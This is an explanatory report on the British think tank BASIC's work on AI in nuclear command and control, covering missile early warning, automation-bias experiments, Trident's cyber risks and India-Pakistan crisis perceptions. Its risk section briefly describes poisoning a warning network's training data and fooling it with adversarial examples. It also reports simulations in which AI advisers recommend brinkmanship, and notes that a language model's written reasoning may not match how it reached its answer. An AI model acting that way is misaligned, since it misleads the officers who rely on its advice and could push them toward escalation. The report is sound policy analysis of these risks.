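# BASIC on AI in nuclear command, control and decision-making

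## What has BASIC published on AI and nuclear command?

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) is a London think tank that works on nuclear weapons policy. BASIC dates its founding to 1987, as it did in its report *Hacking UK Trident* (Abaimov and Ingram, 2017), though some accounts give 1986. It wants disarmament, arms control and a lower risk of nuclear war, and it works mostly by arranging dialogue between officials and experts from governments that distrust each other. Charities and governments fund this work. British Pugwash (a branch of the international scientists' movement against nuclear weapons), the Network for Social Change and the Polden-Puckham Charitable Foundation have supported its research on technology. Canada's Department of National Defence funded a 2024 report and a project on military AI that BASIC announced in December 2025.

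BASIC has published a lot about technologies that might destabilise nuclear deterrence, but relatively little about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Which publications are relevant to NC3 depends on the steps between a warning and a launch.

### How a warning becomes an order

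Each nuclear state has its own arrangements. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, describe mainly the American one, which by some estimates has more than 200 separate systems. In simplified form it runs like this:

1. Sensors pick up a possible attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, ground radars track the missile, and radar aircraft fill gaps in the coverage. AI could help here by separating launches from the ordinary background faster than current software does.
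2. Computers and officers assess the signal. Software raises an alert when readings cross preset thresholds, and in the United States only when at least two independent sensor systems agree. It then calculates where each missile is heading and how long it will take, while staff at command centres check whether the alarm is genuine. AI could merge the different data feeds and help to tell warheads from decoys.
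3. Advisers and software set out the options. Programs in the command centres already display possible responses and their consequences. AI could go further and recommend a course of action, or keep re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives.
4. The leader decides. In the United States only the president can order nuclear use.
5. The order goes out. A pre-programmed system composes an authenticated message once a human has decided. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites can reach submerged submarines, and E-6B aircraft can relay the message if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. AI could find working routes through a jammed or damaged network.

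Early warning covers the sensors and the assessment, decision support covers the advice, and launch authority is the decision itself. These categories overlap in practice, since the software that merges sensor data also feeds the screens on which commanders compare options. But the distinction matters a lot for promises about human control. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects that agreement with the popular fear of leaders outsourcing their judgment to a machine. The agreement concerns launch authority, so a president could honour it fully and still rely on software to assess the situation and rank the options.

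Because so much is classified, it is hard to know how far AI has already entered the chain. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the United States has begun to build advanced models into it. Their best evidence is the March 2025 testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernising NC3 and added that human judgement would remain the final authority. They also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This evidence seems weaker because the laboratories mainly design and maintain warheads, so testing a model there shows little about what command centres use.

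The American chain is also a poor guide to some of the countries BASIC studies. China's system is simpler and has less Cold War hardware to work around, so new technology is easier to install. India and Pakistan concentrate command close to their political centres, under bodies led by their prime ministers. Saltini and colleagues note the worry that, because of this concentration, a single failure could do a lot of damage.

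### Deep learning and the two kinds of false reading

Much of the automation in warning systems follows rules that engineers wrote down, such as raising an alert if a heat signature exceeds a certain value. Deep learning systems learn from examples instead. *Preemptive Discussions* (Anand, Arias and colleagues, 2021), a BASIC paper on early warning, describes deep learning as machine learning with artificial neural networks that have at least one "hidden" layer between input and output. Each layer consists of simple units. A unit typically multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output to the layer above. Engineers train the network by running many examples through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. Because the criterion for identifying a launch is contained in the weights, often millions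 of them, and no one has written it down, operators may struggle to say afterwards what set off an alarm.

A false positive is an alarm when there is no attack, and a false negative is a failure to raise an alarm when there is one. Anand and colleagues extend both terms to cover preparations as well as missiles in flight. Under their definition, a system produces a false positive if it wrongly reports that an adversary is readying its missiles.

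For any given detector, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The American two-sensor rule illustrates this. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that each sensor system gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days and misses 1% of real launches. If their errors are unrelated, both give a false alarm on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one day in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a single sensor. But the pair misses a launch whenever either sensor does, which happens 1 − 0.99² of the time, or about 2%. The hundredfold reduction in false alarms also depends on the errors being unrelated. If one neural network interpreted both feeds, a single flaw in it could corrupt both readings at once, and much of the benefit of having two sensors would disappear.

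A false alarm is also more dangerous when forces can act on it quickly. Forces on high alert can launch within minutes of an order, which leaves very little time to discover the mistake.

### Submarines and hacking, 2015 to 2017

BASIC's work on this subject began with submarines. The United Kingdom's only nuclear weapon system is Trident, a force of four Vanguard-class submarines armed with ballistic missiles, so anything that makes them easier to find or disrupt is a problem for the whole British deterrent. In 2015, according to BASIC's *Technological Risk* page, BASIC and British Pugwash began a multi-year project on technical innovations that might threaten such submarines. They held roundtables with scientists and a large conference in London in September 2016. In July 2016, BASIC also published David Hambling's report on unmanned systems in anti-submarine warfare. Drones that hunt submarines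 may well rely on AI, but this AI is outside the command chain and affects command only by making the forces under it less secure.

The cyber work started at about the same time. In July 2016 BASIC published a primer on Trident's cyber vulnerabilities by Aleem Datoo and Paul Ingram, which the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility cites in *Could Trident be hacked?* Ingram, then BASIC's executive director, later wrote *Hacking UK Trident* (June 2017) with Stanislav Abaimov, a doctoral researcher in cyber security in Rome.

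Abaimov and Ingram argue that Trident is not safe from hackers just because its computers are "air-gapped", meaning physically isolated from the internet and from civilian networks. They accept that the gap severely limits what a remote hacker can do in real time, but argue that a patient attacker can get in earlier. Someone could plant malicious code while contractors are building the submarine, its missiles or their components, or during maintenance and software updates, and design it to stay dormant until a particular event. Stuxnet, the malware that hit Iran's centrifuges, reached the isolated plant at Natanz through unsuspecting subcontractors. An attacker might also use radio transmissions from shore to send false messages or activate code already on board, though this route is narrow.

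Abaimov and Ingram have state attackers in mind. They dismiss the scenario of a teenager in a basement hacking a missile and starting a war, and they think these operations are beyond all but the best-resourced non-state groups. Even without a successful attack, a government that suspects a compromise may lose confidence that its submarines could retaliate. They also warn that if cyber interference left people unable to tell a malfunction from an attack, it could create an incentive to launch early. They recommend heavy spending on cyber protection across the supply chain of the replacement Dreadnought-class submarines, and designs that assume an intruder has already got in.

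The argument that an air gap does not guarantee security looks sound, given Stuxnet, but whether anyone could carry out such an attack on Trident is a separate question. Abaimov and Ingram used only public information, say that their conclusions cannot be final, and illustrate the threat with invented intelligence memos. The Ministry of Defence had already told the press in 2016 that it continually assessed the security of the deterrent, including against cyber threats. How reassuring that is depends on how much one trusts the assessors. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, told the *Guardian* that it was "irresponsibly complacent" to imagine that such systems were immune, in remarks BASIC reproduced in *UK’s Trident nuclear submarines ‘vulnerable to catastrophic hack’*.

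This report is not about AI, but its supply-chain argument applies fairly directly to AI. A neural network for early warning would reach a command centre much as other software does, through contractors and updates. Its training data would also give an attacker one more thing to tamper with.

### From the 2021 paper to the military AI project

Through its Technological Risk programme, BASIC undertakes to monitor how disruptive technologies, including AI, affect "nuclear command-and-control systems and delivery platforms". But most of the publications on its programme page cover other subjects, such as cruise missiles, drones, long-range conventional strike weapons and the dumping of reactors at sea.

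The exception came from the Emerging Voices Network (EVN), BASIC's international network of early-career specialists. In 2021 its Disruptive Technology Working Group contributed *Preemptive Discussions* to a collection on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The eight-page paper, which has ten named authors, explains to diplomats and officials the possible benefits and harms of deep learning in missile early warning, and recommends ways for states to discuss the subject.

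BASIC returned to AI in March 2024 with *Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements* (Spedding, 2024), which assessed 22 technological trends for the Canadian defence department. Chris Spedding had managed the Technological Risk programme. None of the 22 trends is AI in nuclear command. The closest is decision-support AI for military purposes, which has a short entry in the annex.

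BASIC's South Asia studies look at how emerging and disruptive technologies, including AI, could affect crises between India and Pakistan. Eva-Nour Repussard reported on a 2024 survey of perceptions, and a second report, on risks and responsibilities, appeared in 2025. Mhairi McClafferty then examined the role of perceptions in the May 2025 crisis. The studies are about crisis management, with nuclear command in the background because both countries have nuclear weapons.

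The project that BASIC announced in December 2025 is closer in theme, though the announcement, *Exploring Best Practices for the Responsible Military Use of AI*, does not mention nuclear weapons. It describes a study of how people supervise, understand and answer for military decisions that they make with machine help, comparing Canada's approach with those of its partners. The programme in charge, now called Responsibilities and Global Governance, covers more than nuclear weapons. *Assembling Peace through Dialogue* (2026) says its purpose is to support governance frameworks for weapons and dual-use technologies generally.

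### One paper, and whose views it states

BASIC therefore seems to have published only one work devoted to AI in NC3, the 2021 EVN paper. Its site index of May 2026, which goes back to about June 2024, lists no full report on the subject, and the Technological Risk page has none among its older publications. Both lists could have missed a briefing or blog post, but probably not a major study.

BASIC does not necessarily endorse what it publishes. *Hacking UK Trident* and Spedding's report carry the same notice, which says that the authors are responsible for the opinions and that BASIC does not necessarily share them, although BASIC's executive director co-wrote the first and a BASIC manager wrote the second. Several of the South Asia articles carry similar notices. *Preemptive Discussions* is best credited to its working group. BASIC gives its own views on its web pages, sometimes bluntly.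 Its summary of *Hacking UK Trident* says that claims of an impenetrable air gap "are false".

Former staff have also written on these subjects for other institutions. Marina Favaro managed BASIC's emerging technologies programme from 2020 to 2021, but King's College London published her study, *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (Favaro, 2021). She had experts score ten technologies on how they might affect a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear state, then used machine learning to sort them into four clusters. Her scoring method, STREAM, began in transport research at RAND, and as far as she knew nobody had applied it to nuclear policy before. BASIC later used STREAM for its 2024 South Asia survey.

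Marion Messmer, a former co-director of BASIC, wrote *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) for Chatham House, another London institute, in June 2025. It deals more directly with the risks of bringing AI into nuclear decision-making, including concerns about large language models.

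## What could AI do to missile early warning?

Anand and colleagues expect deep learning to enter early warning through individual components that process images or sound, rather than as a single AI system that watches for attacks and reports them. They think careful use in these components could make an accidental nuclear war less likely.

Before any launch, neural networks could classify objects in satellite images and flag departures from routine, so that a government learned of a threat earlier. Once missiles are in the air, similar networks could track them faster and more accurately by merging more data. With fewer false alarms, leaders would be less likely to start a war by mistake. A surprise attack would also be harder to carry out if the system missed fewer real threats. Earlier and clearer warning would give leaders more time to decide.

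The paper lists three uses for that time: crisis diplomacy, protecting the likely targets (for example, by evacuating people or intercepting missiles) and pre-emption. It is odd to count pre-emption as a benefit, because a government that strikes first on a software prediction starts the war itself, and may do so when no attack was coming.

AI could plausibly reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, and so to discard false tracks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, accepts that AI could raise false alarms of its own but thinks the risk is "likely modest"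 compared with that of today's semi-automated assessment. Neither Long nor Anand and colleagues give error rates. The 2021 paper includes no experiment and bases its case for better accuracy on deep learning's results in other fields.

### Where the errors would come from

No country has records of a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test a network on simulated ones, which may not match what real sensors would pick up. Long thinks AI suits this work partly because of the extensive historical data, by which he means data on missile launches. Those are plentiful because states regularly test missiles and put satellites into orbit. A network could learn from them what one launch looks like, but not what a hundred simultaneous launches look like when the attacker is jamming the radars and has already destroyed some of the satellites. So engineers can measure false positives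 fairly well in peacetime, while any figure for false negatives in a major attack is close to a guess. Anand and colleagues expect deep learning to improve its own accuracy over time, but it would have no feedback from real attacks to learn from.

An adversary could also interfere with the data. It could poison the training examples, corrupting them so that the network learns a false association. It could also use an adversarial example, which is an input with small, deliberate changes that lead a trained network to the wrong answer. Adversarial examples are hard to defend against because the attacker may not need access to the training data or the weights. The paper treats accidental failures of this kind as at least equally worrying. Many different sets of weights can fit the same training examples but disagree about unfamiliar input, and ordinary testing may not reveal which set the engineers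 have. In peacetime, accidental failures look like the bigger problem. A rival might want to hide a real attack, but it has little reason to fake one, since that would invite retaliation. Weather and sunlight, however, produce strange readings every day.

Errors can then spread through a tightly coupled system, where each part feeds the next without a pause for somebody to catch them. If one program merges the sensor feeds and passes the result straight to the software that calculates trajectories and to the screens that display responses, a merging error would show up in both, and an officer might mistake their agreement for confirmation. Anand and colleagues warn that a single error could quickly lead to accidental nuclear use. That warning seems too strong for the American system, given its two-sensor rule and the president's sole authority to launch. It better fits a state that has fewer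 sensors and keeps its forces on high alert.

The last two risks concern the operators. They may be unable to explain why a network raised an alarm or stayed silent, and they may show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. An officer can check an alarm by asking whether the machine's reasons make sense. If the network gives no reasons that a person can follow, the officer has to rely on independent judgement about whether an attack is likely. Automation bias weakens that judgement, so the officer has little basis for rejecting the alarm, despite having the authority to do so.

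Anand and colleagues recognise that opacity can also have the opposite effect and make operators distrust a system that is right. In either case, the officer's trust does not depend on whether the particular alarm is true.

### How many alarms would be real?

Even a very good warning system would give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives one false alarm a year and never misses an attack, and that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over a thousand years it would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. If AI cut the false alarms tenfold, that share would rise to about 1%.

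| False alarms | Yearly chance of attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The tenfold improvement is worth having because it removes nine in ten occasions for a catastrophic mistake. But 99 in 100 alarms from the improved system would still be false, so an officer would be wrong to treat one as probably genuine.

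Independent evidence helps more. If a separate radar that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time in either direction also reports missiles, the chance that an alarm from the original system is real rises from 0.1% to about 9%. For the improved system, it rises from 1% to about 50%. These figures also depend on the chance of attack, which is much higher in a severe crisis than in a quiet year. Someone has to estimate that chance, at least roughly, from the political situation. Agahi makes the related point that AI may be good at detecting launches but still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a threat.

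In the best-known false alarm, a person did this reasoning. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as the heat of missile engines. In interviews years later, Petrov explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he had doubted the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing.

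Deep learning might well have prevented this alarm. Sunlight on clouds belongs to the ordinary background, and engineers can collect as much data on that as they like. But Petrov's reasons for doubt are worth looking at too. He distrusted the system because it was immature, and he could compare it with a separate one. An officer with a mature AI system, proven over years and already merging the satellite and radar data, would have neither reason. That officer would still know that five missiles make a strange first strike, which is knowledge about the enemy's intentions and came from outside the sensors altogether. (Petrov was also one link in a chain, and his superiors might have stopped the alarm if he had not.)

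### Do people trust the machine too much?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to AI advice on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten timed rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests, and whether the recommendation was correct was random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

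Participants switched in about 23% of the rounds with advice. Among people who received AI advice, the probability of switching was 19% for those least familiar with AI, 29% for those with middling familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces overconfidence.

This measure captures reliance on AI, which is only sometimes a mistake, since advisers are meant to help people switch to correct answers. Participants got an average of just 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The study is stronger evidence that familiarity changes how people use AI than that people trust it too much.

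A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguishes good advice from bad. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for skill in the practice rounds, among other things, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets' rate was less than half the civilians' on both measures, which gives some support to the view that training helps, although the study cannot show that training caused the difference.

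The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested, as any AI that reaches a nuclear command centre will be. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, because the researchers randomised that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. Anyone who did not switch answers counts as having rejected the advice, and 516 cadet trials is about the number that 236 cadets would produce in all their easier rounds with AI advice. If the trials do include all those rounds, the count includes people who had the right answer from the start.

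In 2003, errors in the automated identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. By contrast, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, they had rejected their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Neither experiment provides much direct evidence about nuclear warning. Identifying aircraft is a junior task, and the participants worked alone and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The experiments also tested only whether people follow a wrong recommendation. They could not test whether people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm, which is how automation bias would turn a false negative into a disaster.

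A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. In the invented example above, suppose officers wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 of the original system's false alarms. At one false alarm a year, they would accept one per thousand years. The improved system gives a false alarm only once a decade, but if its record leads officers to accept 1 in 100 of them, the rate is still one per thousand years. Officers would also have less practice, because many would finish a posting without seeing an alarm. Nobody has measured how trust changes in a warning centre, so this example shows only how large the effect would have to be to cancel the improvement.

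### Who keeps the minutes saved?

Whether AI gives leaders more time to think depends on what else changes. In an invented example, missiles arrive after 25 minutes. Assessing the warning takes 5 minutes, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes 8, so the leader has 12 minutes to think. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, the leader has 15. But suppose the same software also produces a ranked list of responses immediately, and the procedures now require a decision by minute 10. The leader then has only 8 minutes, 4 fewer than without AI, even though the assessment is faster.

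Anand and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that the demand to fight at "machine speed" may make automation bias worse in a crisis, but they do not apply this point to their claim about time. US Strategic Command's 2025 posture statement, quoted in Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), suggests that they should have. In it, the command promises to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decision. The command could keep both promises and still leave the president less time to decide.

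Shooting down a missile requires speed, because an interceptor launched too late will miss. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. But a president can wait for the facts before retaliating if enough submarines would survive an attack. The pressure to respond within minutes comes mainly from forces that an attack might destroy on the ground, and faster software doesn't make those forces less vulnerable.

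The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 worried most about speed. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because slow, human diplomatic channels encourage restraint. On balance, the argument that AI would save time looks like the weakest part of the 2021 paper's case for it. After a launch, the possible gain is a few minutes at most, and institutions can easily use it up. Before a launch, the gain could be hours or days, but the evidence is also most ambiguous then, since an exercise and preparations for an attack can look much the same.

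### What is in use now, and what language models change

Mishra and Reiner say that most of the AI in nuclear command today is narrow and fairly old-fashioned. Missile warning, for instance, still relies on hand-written rules. The most ambitious system they describe, Pathfinder at the North American air-defence command NORAD, combines data from more than 300 sensors that used to be in separate systems.

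Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI software to merge scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The unit said current tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. The request is for missile defence software, and a working product may be years off. The Air Force also wants an AI interface for maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. That use is much safer, because a mistake would delay a repair.

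Observers disagree about how quickly AI is being integrated into nuclear command, and the evidence cited here is all American. Mishra and Reiner think integration is gaining momentum, and point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Their view is more recent and seems better supported, since a change in what official documents mention is weak evidence of what command centres have installed. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technologies.

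None of these accounts describes a large language model detecting launches. Such a model would more plausibly summarise intelligence, answer an officer's questions or draft options. Long describes three steps by which it might reach a president. The first is a digital version of the binder of nuclear options, the second is an interface that offers information the president has not asked for, and the third is an interface that recommends a course of action. He thinks the risk probably grows with each step.

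Most of the 2021 paper's technical worries also apply to language models. These models are trained on a great deal of history, doctrine and fiction about nuclear crises, but they have no more records of a real attack to learn from than any other system. Mishra and Reiner still list scarce military data, resistance to deliberate deception and trustworthy reasoning among the unsolved problems.

The worry about explanations needs the most revision, because a language model can set out its reasoning step by step. Mishra and Reiner think this makes the model more transparent and easier to verify. An officer can check the written steps, which an image classifier usually doesn't provide. But those steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, and a fluent justification for a false alarm could be more persuasive than an alert with no explanation.

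Language models can also be unpredictable, a problem the paper did not discuss. Nuclear planners have traditionally preferred deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers can turn the randomness off, but small changes in wording may still change the answer. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and said this makes them hard to certify in general. They wanted evaluators to test the operators and the AI together, because a model's accuracy alone does not show what an officer will do with its advice.

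## How could AI make rivals misread each other in a crisis?

AI can make a crisis more dangerous even if the software works and its operators use it sensibly, because a rival has to guess what it can do and what it is for. Anand and colleagues make this argument about surveillance. A neural network that spots attack preparations in satellite images gives a state earlier warning. But it may also be able to find a rival's mobile missiles, which the state could then try to destroy first.

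Mobile missiles are often part of a state's second-strike force, the weapons it expects to have left after a nuclear attack. They survive by moving around so that an enemy doesn't know where to aim. Anand and colleagues expect that a state that believes AI can find its mobile missiles will have reason to build more nuclear weapons and to rush its own AI into service, perhaps before the technology is ready.

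A country may build more weapons because of a false belief about a rival's AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 50 mobile launchers and wants at least 10 to survive an attack. If it thinks the rival could destroy half of them, it expects 25 to survive, which is more than enough. If it then believes that new software has raised the rival's success rate to 90%, it expects only 5 to survive and would need another 50 launchers to expect 10. If the software were in fact useless, and the rival knew this, the rival would see the country doubling its launchers for no obvious reason.

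Anand and colleagues conclude that the perception of a capability often matters more than the capability itself. This seems right for surveillance software, which outsiders cannot count or inspect as they can missiles. But they give no example of a state reacting to a perceived capability rather than a real one. Even after finding the launchers, an attacker would have to track nearly all of them until its warheads landed, since a few survivors could retaliate. So a government could believe that AI had made its missiles easier to find and still doubt that anyone would dare to attack them.

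### A forecast about politics more than weapons

In his 2024 report on arms control, Spedding looked at a much wider set of technologies. For each of the 22 trends, he asked whether it could materially change:

- nuclear weapons or their delivery systems
- the monitoring and verification of arms control agreements
- the conditions in which states negotiate those agreements

He also asked whether each trend would help or hinder the others, and whether it would be a "step-change", meaning a new capability or major disruption rather than a gradual improvement. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "somewhat influential", "influential", "very influential" and "step-change". He then checked the results in interviews with technical experts from outside nuclear policy, though he does not say how many.

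The experts expected few step-changes that would directly affect nuclear weapons. Better materials and manufacturing would improve the weapons gradually, and new delivery systems such as hypersonic glide vehicles would probably remain a niche beside ballistic missiles. Even drones that hunt missile submarines get only an "influential", because diesel-electric drones cannot match the submarines' performance. AI would have more effect on the politics around the weapons, as governments came to rely on it for analysis, cyber operations and even diplomacy. Three entries in the report's annex are most relevant to misreading a rival:

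| Trend | Rating | How it could affect arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support AI for military purposes | Influential | Others could see the use of AI advice as escalatory or cavalier, and unequal access could deepen global divides |
| AI-generated media | Step-change | Personalised and fabricated content could make people distrust news outlets and governments |
| Autonomous computer network operations | Step-change | AI could launch cyberattacks in volumes that upset delicate security relationships |

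Cyberattacks currently take a long time to plan and are hard to repeat quickly, as the war in Ukraine showed. The cyber rating reflects the possibility that AI might remove that limit. The entry on military advice is mostly about perception. A government that thinks software is advising the other side's generals may expect them to act rashly, even if the advice is excellent. Spedding bases this rating on ethical and equity concerns, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous such advice would be in a nuclear crisis.

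The ratings are estimates of how much a technology would matter if it reached its potential, and don't account for how likely that is. Room-temperature superconductors are also rated "step-change", although Spedding thinks making one may be close to impossible. Leaving out likelihood makes the ratings hard to prove wrong, but he also lists signs of progress that can be checked.

Several of the signs he named have since appeared. For cyber operations, one was a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems find and repair software flaws. DARPA held the final in August 2025. The other was AI security agents, which are now on sale. For media, one sign was a reputable outlet apologising for a story based on an AI-generated narrative. Something close to this happened in May 2025, when, according to Neog in *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, news channels showed AI-generated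 footage of fighting between India and Pakistan and later had to retract it. Scharre and Depp describe how AI has also become part of planning and intelligence work at the Pentagon.

The technical side of the forecast therefore looks accurate so far. The political side is harder to judge because arms control had stalled before these technologies matured. Spedding was already writing about how to re-establish it, so its continued weakness is not much evidence that AI is the cause.

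### What Indian and Pakistani experts expected

India and Pakistan are nuclear rivals with very little warning time between them. BASIC research found that each trusts the other to show restraint in a crisis. BASIC's later South Asia project, which the British government funded, studied whether new technologies would weaken that trust.

It began with a survey. *Perceptions of Emerging & Disruptive Technologies on Crisis Prevention & Management* (Repussard, 2024) reports that BASIC sent questions to 109 experts in July and August 2024, and 44 replied: 20 Pakistanis, 13 Indians and 11 people from outside South Asia. They worked in universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Using the STREAM method, they scored 11 technologies, four of them uses of AI, on their likely effect on India-Pakistan crises. The scale ran from 1 (highly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (highly positive).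 The table gives the average scores from Indian, Pakistani and other respondents, in that order.

| Use of AI | Effect on preventing crises | Effect on managing crises |
|---|---|---|
| Command, communications, intelligence and surveillance | 4.0 / 4.0 / 3.8 | 3.8 / 4.0 / 3.7 |
| Information warfare | 2.8 / 2.6 / 2.5 | 3.1 / 3.1 / 3.0 |
| Weapons | 3.4 / 2.9 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 3.2 / 3.5 |
| Cyber operations | 3.1 / 3.1 / 3.4 | 3.4 / 3.5 / 3.3 |

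The top row is the closest to nuclear command, and its scores are roughly neutral. Because the scores are averages, they could mean either that the experts expected little effect or that half were hopeful and half alarmed. The definition respondents received may also have raised the scores, because it described this kind of AI as improving data processing and decision-making.

The questionnaire asked directly whether each technology would strengthen or erode NC3, and whether it would give leaders more or less time to decide. Those answers may be more useful than the combined scores, but Repussard publishes only the scores.

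Information warfare, which includes deepfakes and automated propaganda, scored worst of the 11 technologies on preventing crises. (Repussard's text says that the experts thought it even worse for managing crises, but the scores show the opposite.) It was also the only technology that Indian and Pakistani respondents each considered more mature in the other country. At least one group must be wrong, which makes this the survey's most direct evidence of misperception. Repussard suggests that states show off their missiles but keep quiet about their propaganda tools, which seems a plausible explanation.

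Repussard also finds signs of national bias, because Indians rated technologies in which India leads more favourably. For instance, Indians gave missile defence 4.1 for preventing crises, while Pakistanis gave it 3.1. This gap mostly disappears for AI. On the same measure, the two groups' scores matched for AI in command and for AI in cyber operations. AI may therefore be easier for the two countries to discuss than missile defence.

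The evidence is weaker for her finding that experts see technologies as more disruptive once they mature. She compared 11 very different technologies at one moment, and the mature ones may simply be more threatening. A single survey cannot show that anyone's opinion changed as a technology developed.

All these numbers come from very small groups that may not represent expert opinion in either country, because many of the respondents already knew BASIC or people in its network. If all 13 Indians answered a question, one of them switching from 1 to 7 would move the Indian average by almost half a point, which is more than many of the differences in the table.

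### "They have nothing to fear from us"

BASIC followed the survey with two unofficial meetings of Indian and Pakistani experts and officials, in Manama in November 2024 and in Istanbul in February 2025. The project's final report, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025), covers both the survey and the meetings.

BASIC's main explanation for misreading is what Nicholas Wheeler, a professor at the University of Birmingham, calls a peaceful or defensive self-image. People who know that their intentions are peaceful tend to assume that the enemy knows it too. When the enemy reacts with alarm, they conclude that it must be hostile or feigning alarm. In 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said the Soviet Union need not worry about a planned missile shield because it knew perfectly well that the United States would never strike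 first, but the Soviet Union did not know this.

Something similar happened in Manama, where one participant said that their country's quantum computing was no threat because it would only protect against cyberattacks. The participant from the other country replied that it would also make cyberattacks more effective. Many uses of AI can likewise look defensive to one country and offensive to another. The surveillance network that Anand and colleagues describe is a warning system to its owner and a targeting system to the country it watches, and both descriptions could be accurate.

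The final report also covers the danger of short decision times. Missiles would take only minutes to fly between India and Pakistan, and a flood of fast-moving information could overwhelm the people in charge. They might then rely on AI for advice, and the AI might recommend brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising the risk of disaster for both sides in the hope that the other backs down. Repussard and colleagues write that a number of simulations have shown this risk, but they support the claim with two articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, one of them about an imagined future. The claim needs better evidence.

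Participants in Istanbul strongly agreed that humans should always stay in the NC3 loop, because an algorithm could exaggerate a threat and leave no time to correct the mistake. Participants in the two meetings also saw benefits, as AI might quickly expose fake videos or help leaders make sense of a crisis with many things happening at once.

The report's remedy is the Nuclear Responsibilities Approach, which BASIC developed with the University of Birmingham's Institute for Conflict, Cooperation and Security. India and Pakistan have no binding arms control and look unlikely to agree on any, so the approach concentrates on behaviour and tries to get rivals to agree on norms of restraint through structured dialogue. It assumes that neither side can be secure in the nuclear age unless the other is too. Leaders need what Wheeler and his co-author Ken Booth call "security dilemma sensibility",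 the ability to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear rather than aggression. Before deploying a new surveillance system, for example, Indian officials would ask how it looked from Pakistan and what might make it less frightening.

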